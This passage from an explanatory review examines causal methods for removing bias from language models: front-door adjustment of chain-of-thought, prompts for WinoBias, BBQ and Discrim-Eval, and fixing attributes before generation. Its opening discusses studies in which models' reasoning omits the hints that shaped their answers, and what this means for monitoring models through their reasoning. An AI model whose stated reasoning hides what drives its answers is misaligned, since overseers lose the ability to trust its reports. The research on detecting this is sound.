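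In a simpler test, they replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. This changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for Llama-3.2-3B with one type of hint. They reasonably take this as evidence that the reasoning often matters. But the other answers stayed the same without any reasoning, so in those cases the direct path was enough to produce the hinted answer. A third test, which makes the model unlearn one reasoning step, gave higher rates of apparent faithfulness. It is weaker evidence about the text as a mediator, because the model then answers without writing any reasoning.

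Zaman and Srivastava also sampled each answer many times. When the hint came from a professor, the chance that at least one of 16 chains mentioned it was close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B but below 50% for the other two models. For hints in the form of metadata or visual marks, extra samples made little difference. Some omissions therefore vary from one chain to the next, but others persist across samples.

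An older test compares a model's answers with and without a chain of thought, and counts a match as a sign that the reasoning was unnecessary. In *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) studied models from 2024 and earlier and found that the rate of matches closely followed accuracy (R² = 0.74) after correcting for the models' bias toward certain answer letters. A capable model can often reach the right answer either way, so a match shows that the model can answer without the reasoning, but not that it ignored the reasoning when it was present.

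The evidence from both sides suggests that the prompt influences the answer partly through the reasoning and partly directly. This is good news for people who want to monitor models by reading their reasoning, but front-door adjustment requires all of the influence to pass through the reasoning. To motivate their work, Zhang and colleagues cite findings that a model's answer often does not follow from its chain of thought, which also conflicts with this requirement.

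Computing the inner sum literally could still help with debiasing. In the invented film reviews, suppose that the director's name adds its 0.05 entirely through the direct path and leaves the reasoning unchanged. A researcher could take the reasoning for a favourable review and have the model score it twice, once with the name in the prompt and once without. The two scores, 0.85 and 0.80, average to 0.825 whether or not the original review contained the name. Averaging therefore removes the bias, although it wrongly estimates the name's effect as zero. Causal Prompting does not average in this way, because the original question stays in the prompt during the second round.

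### The arrow from the confounder to the reasoning

The other two conditions fail if U affects the reasoning as well as the prompt and the answer. U then opens a path X ← U → R, which violates the second condition, and a path R ← U → Y, which adjusting for X does not block. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that, to simplify, they "ignore the edges between U and R". In the appendix they add that they cannot guarantee that chains of thought introduce no new bias, and that a graph with the extra arrows would be very hard to handle.

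They defend the simpler graph by observing that models often reason correctly at first and go wrong in the last step. That does happen, but in one of the wrong chains for the merchant example, the mistake is in the reasoning and the answer follows from it. The model writes that the merchant should choose the option with the highest total value, then correctly calculates the profit on that option. The same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer, so it would be surprising if a bias affected only the answer.

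Zhang and colleagues also argue that using several clusters makes a single biased line of reasoning less likely to determine the answer. This helps if the errors differ from chain to chain. But if a stereotype biases most chains in the same direction, the biased clusters will have most of the weight. Corrected demonstrations may be a better safeguard, but they work by giving the model new information, which the front-door formula does not account for.

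### Reading the graph as a description of the training corpus

The best reply to these objections is that the graph describes how the training corpus was produced. The writers' backgrounds and beliefs influenced both what they wrote about and what they concluded. A model that imitates them learns P(y | x) from confounded data, and a developer might prefer the answers it would have learned from an unconfounded corpus. On this reading, U is a real confounder and P(y | do(x)) differs from P(y | x).

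But the front-door conditions must then hold in the corpus, and they probably do not. In the 100 film reviews, 80% of those that name the director are favourable, but the name has no effect on the verdict, and the correct value of P(favourable | do(name)) is 50%. Suppose that each review gives reasons that fully determine its verdict. The director then affects both the reasons and the chance that the name appears, so the second condition fails. The probability of a favourable verdict given the reasons is the same with or without the name, so the inner sum equals that probability, and the formula returns the original 80%.

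The probabilities in the formula would also have to describe the corpus. Chains sampled from a model trained to be an assistant may differ greatly from the reasoning of the people who wrote the corpus, many of whom gave no reasons. The corpus reading therefore makes the confounding plausible but does not show that front-door adjustment removes it. A researcher could test the adjustment by training a small model on artificial text with a known confounder and checking whether the method recovers the known effect.

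### Later versions

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Unbiased Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks in Large Language Models*, relax the conditions for questions that come with reference passages. Their *conditional front-door* criterion allows an observed variable E, here the passages, to affect both the question and the reasoning, provided that adjusting for E blocks the paths this opens. The formula becomes

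P(y | do(x)) = Σ_e P(e) · Σ_r P(r | x, e) · Σ_x′ P(y | r, x′, e) · P(x′ | e)

They then drop the sum over x′, on the grounds that the question is fixed. This removes the part of the formula that deals with the hidden confounder. In the simpler formula without E, the same step gives

Σ_r P(r | x) · P(y | r, x) = P(y | x)

which is the ordinary probability of the answer given the prompt. In the smoking example, it would return the uncorrected rates of 0.68 and 0.22.

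In practice, the method replaces key names in the passages and generates new reasoning. Among the new chains that resemble an original one, it counts how often the answer changes and uses that share in place of P(y | r, x, e). An answer thus gets more weight if it depends on the passages. This is a sensible way to detect answers that come from memory, but it measures the answer's sensitivity to the passages, not the probability in the formula. With Llama-3-8B, the method's average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, was 53.43 on four datasets, compared with 50.17 for self-consistency and 48.89 for Causal Prompting. Causal Prompting did beat self-consistency on exactly correct answers, by 37.91% to 36.31%.

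*Debiasing Large Language Models via Adaptive Causal Prompting with Sketch-of-Thought* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a small classifier to choose between the standard and conditional formulas for each question. It also replaces full chains of thought with short notes made of equations or keywords. It too drops the sum over prompts. Because it keeps the passages fixed, P(e) multiplies every answer's weight by the same number, so the two formulas can choose different answers only if their prompts differ.

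The short notes save computation, usually taking fewer than three steps where full chains can take more than six. The claims about accuracy are less convincing. With Llama-3.1-8B, the method scored 79.71% on GSM8K, compared with 69.67% for Causal Prompting and 30.77% for self-consistency. But self-consistency had scored 82.41% in Zhang and colleagues' experiments with the older Llama-3-8B, so something in the new set-up seems to have lowered its score. With GPT-3.5, Causal Prompting scored higher than the new method on GSM8K (84.18% against 81.50%) and on a test of common sense (78.03% against 74.90%).

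*Mitigating Bias in Large Language Model Based Question Answering* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also applies front-door prompting to question answering. Accuracy can rise while a feature's effect on the prediction stays the same, so a more direct test of debiasing for any of these methods would use counterfactual pairs to measure that effect with and without the method.

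## Prompts that direct a model to facts and away from social cues

The front-door method of Zhang and colleagues treats biases from the training corpus as a hidden confounder. In *Prompting Fairness*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) instead attribute these biases to selection, meaning which texts people wrote and which of those entered the corpus. They derive prompts from this account that steer a model towards facts unrelated to gender, race or other social categories.

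### How selection links gender and occupation

Suppose a corpus has 400 sentences, 100 for each combination of "driver" or "teacher" with "he" or "she", so the occupation doesn't predict the pronoun. We then keep only 80 of the sentences with a male driver, 80 of those with a female teacher, and 20 of each other kind. Now 80% of the drivers are men and 80% of the teachers are women, although neither trait affects the other and they have no common cause. Inclusion in the corpus is a collider, as selection for the website's featured reviews was.

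A second selection can undo the first. If it keeps only a quarter of the stereotyped sentences, 20 of each kind remain and the correlation disappears. Li and colleagues think of a debiasing prompt as this kind of second selection.

They attribute occupational stereotypes entirely to how texts are selected from an imaginary corpus free of historical discrimination. But most drivers in the United States are men, so even a representative sample of texts about real drivers would contain a correlation between being a driver and being male. We cannot tell from the texts which explanation is right, but the prompts do not depend on the answer.

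### From the pronoun to the answer

In the running example, a driver offers a teacher a ride, "but she had an accident on the way". A model may take "she" to be the teacher because it associates teachers with women, although the driver is more likely to have the accident.

In the graph of the corpus, the people involved and the scenario determine a gender-free fact, such as who probably had the accident. Gender and this fact influence the gendered text, which contains "she". A selection variable S links gender to the people and the scenario. The graph of the model's decision has the same structure, but its nodes are the model's internal representations, and both the fact and the gendered text have arrows to the answer. Gender can therefore affect the answer through the gendered text, or through its association with occupations and scenarios, which can affect the model's representation of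 the fact.

The second graph also contains a selection variable called "prompt properly considered", or PPC, which equals 1 when the model takes the prompt into account. Each strategy aims to make gender independent (⊥) of something else when S = 1 and PPC = 1:

| Strategy | Goal | Prompt, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| I. Rely on a gender-free fact | gender ⊥ fact | It is more likely that the driver had the accident than that the teacher did. Given this, who is "she"? |
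| II. Assume equal representation | gender ⊥ occupation, and gender ⊥ scenario | Assume that men and women are equally common among drivers and among teachers. Who is "she"? |
| III. Do not use gender | gender ⊥ gendered text | Answer without using information about gender. Who is "she"? |

Used alone, each strategy leaves a way for bias to affect the prediction. For instance, the model can still react to "she" when the prompt states the fact, and telling it to ignore gender does not change which occupations it associates with women.

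### The independence theorem

Li and colleagues' theorem is that if all the goals are met, the answer Y is independent of the social category A:

Y ⊥ A | S = 1, PPC = 1

Only the fact and the gendered text affect the answer directly, and each is independent of gender, so the answer must be independent of gender too.

This last step needs a stronger condition, as Fawkes and Evans's example of two coins shows. Suppose gender is one coin flip, the fact is the other, and the gendered text records only whether they match. The text and the fact are each independent of gender, but together they determine it exactly, so an answer that uses both can depend completely on gender. The theorem holds if the fact and the text are *jointly* independent of gender, which the separate goals do not guarantee.

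The theorem also assumes a well-trained and well-aligned model, one that has absorbed the patterns in its corpus, uses them when it reasons and always takes the prompt properly into account. Li and colleagues acknowledge that real prompts may not fully achieve their goals. They also say that a prompt does not intervene on the model's internal states, because a user cannot observe those states or set them to chosen values. Karvonen and Marks did set a model's internal states, moving them to the midpoint between two groups. A prompt can only encourage the independence that the theorem requires. Li and colleagues' experiments record the model's answers, so they do not test whether the prompts achieved that independence inside the model.

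### Results on WinoBias

WinoBias is a 2018 test made of sentences like the one about the driver. Each has one version with the stereotyped pronoun and one with the other. The correct answer is the same in both, so the gap in accuracy between them is an average effect of the pronoun, and all of it is bias. Working out whom the pronoun refers to requires knowledge of the world in type I sentences but only grammar in type II.

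Li and colleagues combined strategies I and II in a method they call *Dual Directional Prompting*:

1. Replace the pronoun with each occupation in turn, which gives two gender-free sentences.
2. Ask the model which of the two is more likely in real life (the *base question*).
3. Put its answer in a new prompt, with a statement that both occupations are equally likely to be male or female.
4. Ask the original question.

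These are the type I results for models from 2023, in per cent:

| Model | Counter-stereotyped, plain | Stereotyped, plain | Gap | Counter-stereotyped, combined prompt | Stereotyped, combined prompt | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.96 | 94.03 | 31.07 | 72.73 | 84.67 | 11.94 |
| Claude 2 | 67.57 | 92.13 | 24.56 | 74.08 | 75.17 | 1.09 |
| GPT-4 | 82.50 | 97.96 | 15.47 | 94.57 | 96.74 | 2.17 |

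The usual alternatives were less effective. For GPT-4, asking for step-by-step reasoning left a gap of 11.26 points, and showing 16 solved examples left one of 9.23 points. For GPT-3.5, the examples widened the gap to 47.63 points.

The combined prompt made GPT-4 more accurate overall but Claude 2 less accurate. Claude 2's accuracy, averaged over both kinds of sentence, fell from 79.9% to 74.6%, because it fell 17 points on stereotyped sentences and rose only 6.5 on the others.

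The error analysis suggests why. Li and colleagues recorded whether each model answered the base question and the original question correctly. Since there are only two candidates, two correct or two wrong answers mean that the model chose the same occupation both times. With the combined prompt, Claude 2 did this in about 95% of cases and GPT-4 in 98% to 99%, so the models were mostly repeating their answer to the base question. Claude 2 answered that question correctly only 76% of the time, which limited its final accuracy. It had probably been using the pronoun to get stereotyped sentences right when its world knowledge was not enough.

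The method works much like removing names from CVs. The base question contains no pronoun, so a pronoun cannot affect its answer, and a model that repeats that answer has almost no gap, even if it is often wrong. This causal argument is sound, but it relies on editing the input and does not need selection or the theorem. The method would do harm where gender is a necessary feature. In "My aunt met my uncle after he retired", the pronoun determines who retired, and a gender-free question omits that information.

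### Which instructions mattered

Li and colleagues also tested the two parts of the prompt separately. The table gives the share of counter-stereotyped sentences on which a model answered the base question correctly but the original question wrongly, a sign that the pronoun misled it:

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 39.8% | 26.9% |
| Equal representation only | 32.0% | 25.8% |
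| Fact only | 18.9% | 5.3% |
| Both | 10.6% | 1.8% |

These figures imply that GPT-4 was 71% accurate with the plain question, while the main results put it at 82.5%, so the comparison is approximate, though the ranking is clear. Telling GPT-4 to assume equal representation had almost no effect by itself.

In another experiment, GPT-3.5 fell short of the goal of strategy II. The prompt included the fact and a statement that each occupation was 50% male and 50% female. A model that applied this statement literally would not favor either occupation for "she", but the results imply a gap of about 15 points.

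Strategy III did worst when used alone. Telling Claude 2 not to use gender left a gap of 27.78 points, slightly more than with no instruction, and reduced its accuracy on counter-stereotyped sentences from 67.57% to 55.81%. Mentioning gender may draw attention to it. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) reports that prompts which mention gender change which pronouns models produce. But combining strategies II and III reduced Claude 2's gap to 4.16 points without stating a fact, so stating one is not essential for every model. All three strategies together gave a gap of 1.01 points and an accuracy of about 79%, better than the published combination of I and II.

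### BBQ and Discrim-Eval

BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes, offers two people and "unknown" as answers. Li and colleagues used more than 16,000 questions whose text identifies the right person. They replaced the two people with "Person X" and "Person Y" for the base question, then told the model not to use the social category (strategies I and III). GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy rose in all nine categories, including from 68.98% to 97.69% for sexual orientation, from 68.36% to 97.58% for socio-economic status and from 72.34% to 88.71% for physical appearance.

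Higher accuracy here does not necessarily mean less stereotyping, because a model can also fail these questions by answering "unknown" out of caution, and neutral labels remove the reason for caution. The published scores do not separate these errors from stereotyped answers.

Other debiasing prompts often increase this caution, as Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models*, found with older models. They asked GPT-3.5 to reason step by step about avoiding bias. On questions with a clear answer, its "unknown" responses rose from 7% to 27% and its accuracy fell from 89% to 71%. Yet its bias score improved from 1.87% to 1.49%, because the score leaves out "unknown" answers:

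score = 2 · (stereotyped answers / answers other than "unknown") − 1

A debiasing prompt therefore needs testing on questions with a clear answer and on questions without one, with the "unknown" answers counted separately.

Discrim-Eval asks for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, about people who differ in age, gender and race, and "yes" always favours the person. Li and colleagues first asked the model for a decision without the demographic details, then included that decision in the prompt for the full case. They measured the relative gap, which is the difference between the highest and lowest probability of "yes" across groups, divided by the highest. Adding the first decision to an instruction against discrimination reduced the gap for gender, race and age in all four models tested, including GPT-4. No combination eliminated the gap, and no single instruction was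 best in every case.

Part of this reduction may come from how it was measured. The researchers kept only cases in which the model said "yes" to the neutral version, so every stated decision was a "yes". Suppose two groups have probabilities of 80% and 60%, a relative gap of 25%. If the stated "yes" adds 2 to the log-odds for both, the probabilities become 97% and 92%, and the relative gap falls to 5%, although the difference in log-odds is unchanged. The applicants do benefit, but the result does not show what would happen when the neutral decision is "no".

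### Retests on other models

Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, tested Li and colleagues' method on WinoBias with open-weight models from 2023 and 2024. For each of 40 occupations, they measured how much more often a model chose it when the pronoun was male than when it was female. They averaged the absolute values. They also checked whether the pattern across occupations matched the one the model showed when it simply continued the sentence, with 1 for a perfect correlation:

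| Model | Bias, plain | Bias, with method | Correlation, plain | Correlation, with method | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, with method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 27.8% | 5.7% | 0.98 | 0.69 | 94.9% | 90.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 9.9% | 6.0% | 0.94 | 0.88 | 98.0% | 98.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 27.8% | 16.4% | 0.98 | 0.95 | 94.9% | 96.7% |
| Falcon 40B | 28.2% | 18.0% | 0.97 | 0.93 | 92.8% | 77.1% |

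The paper prints identical plain results for Llama 3 8B and Mistral in every column, so one of those rows may be a copying error. Bias fell in all four models, but much less in Mistral and Falcon than Li and colleagues' results would suggest.

Sivakumar and colleagues emphasize that the correlations mostly stayed high, but this is a weaker criticism than it sounds, because the correlation would be 1 even if every bias shrank to a tenth of its size. They also suggest that better reasoning makes debiasing prompts more effective, but the more capable Llama 3 70B had a higher correlation than the 8B version.

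On Llama 3 8B, the other published prompts did little to reduce bias. An explicit instruction to avoid bias left it at 25.8%, and two methods that prompt the model to examine its own answer left it at 28% to 30%. Stating the opposite of each stereotype, such as that most drummers are women, reduced it to 9.3%, but the correlation became −0.47, so the model had started to favour the reverse stereotypes. Irrelevant statements such as "all people are alive", used as a placebo, left the bias at 28.9%.

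The gains on BBQ did not extend to Llama 3 8B. With Li and colleagues' method, it became less accurate on clear questions in all six categories reported. Its accuracy on those about physical appearance fell from 76.5% to 59.4%, while GPT-4 Turbo's had risen by 16 points. The extra steps may give a small model more chances to make a mistake.

Debiasing prompts can also work for one wording of a question and not for another. *DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) compared positive and negative wordings of the same stereotype, such as "men are more rational" and "women are more emotional". In eight open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, bias on BBQ was about twice as large with negative wording. Existing debiasing prompts reduced average bias but often left the difference between wordings. The paper's method prompts the model to consider the opposite wording, write fairness guidelines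 and revise its answer. It reduced average bias by 93% and the difference by 92%. These figures come from questions whose correct answer is "unknown", so a general shift towards that answer would also improve both.

A prompt written for one model's stereotypes may not suit another's. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) tested ten recent models on phrases associated with men or women. Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 attributed feminine phrases to men more often than masculine phrases to women, while Mistral Small 4 did the reverse. GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 showed no significant difference, though that does not rule out equally strong stereotypes about both genders. With models this varied, a gender-free question is less risky than a prompt that states reverse stereotypes, because it does not depend on the direction of the bias.

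### Fixing the attributes before the model writes

Another way to avoid relying on a model's response to an instruction is to make the sensitive choices outside the model. Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko (2026) do this in *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* for invented profiles, such as a story about a 40-year-old woman that gives her education, employment and salary. They note that Li and colleagues' causal graph describes the model's computation, whereas their own graph relates variables in a population, for which survey data exist.

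As with Plečko and Bareinboim's rule for predictions, an analyst first decides which pathways to allow, such as effects of sex on salary that pass through education. The software then adjusts the population data to match, draws values for the profile and puts them in the prompt as fixed facts. To remove every effect of sex x on the attributes, it computes each attribute Yᵢ as if everyone had the same reference value x₀:

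Yᵢ = fᵢ(x₀, Z, earlier attributes, Uᵢ)

Here Z stands for background characteristics such as age, and Uᵢ stands for chance. The earlier attributes are themselves adjusted values. The researchers tested the method with four models, including Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4-31B, on data about either race or sex. When they removed all effects, including the association through Z, the 95% interval for the remaining difference between groups included zero in all 20 comparisons.

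The guarantee depends on the causal graph and on survey data that represent the right population. It covers only the attributes that the software fixes. The model still generates the story's wording, so it can describe a woman and a man with the same salary in stereotyped ways.
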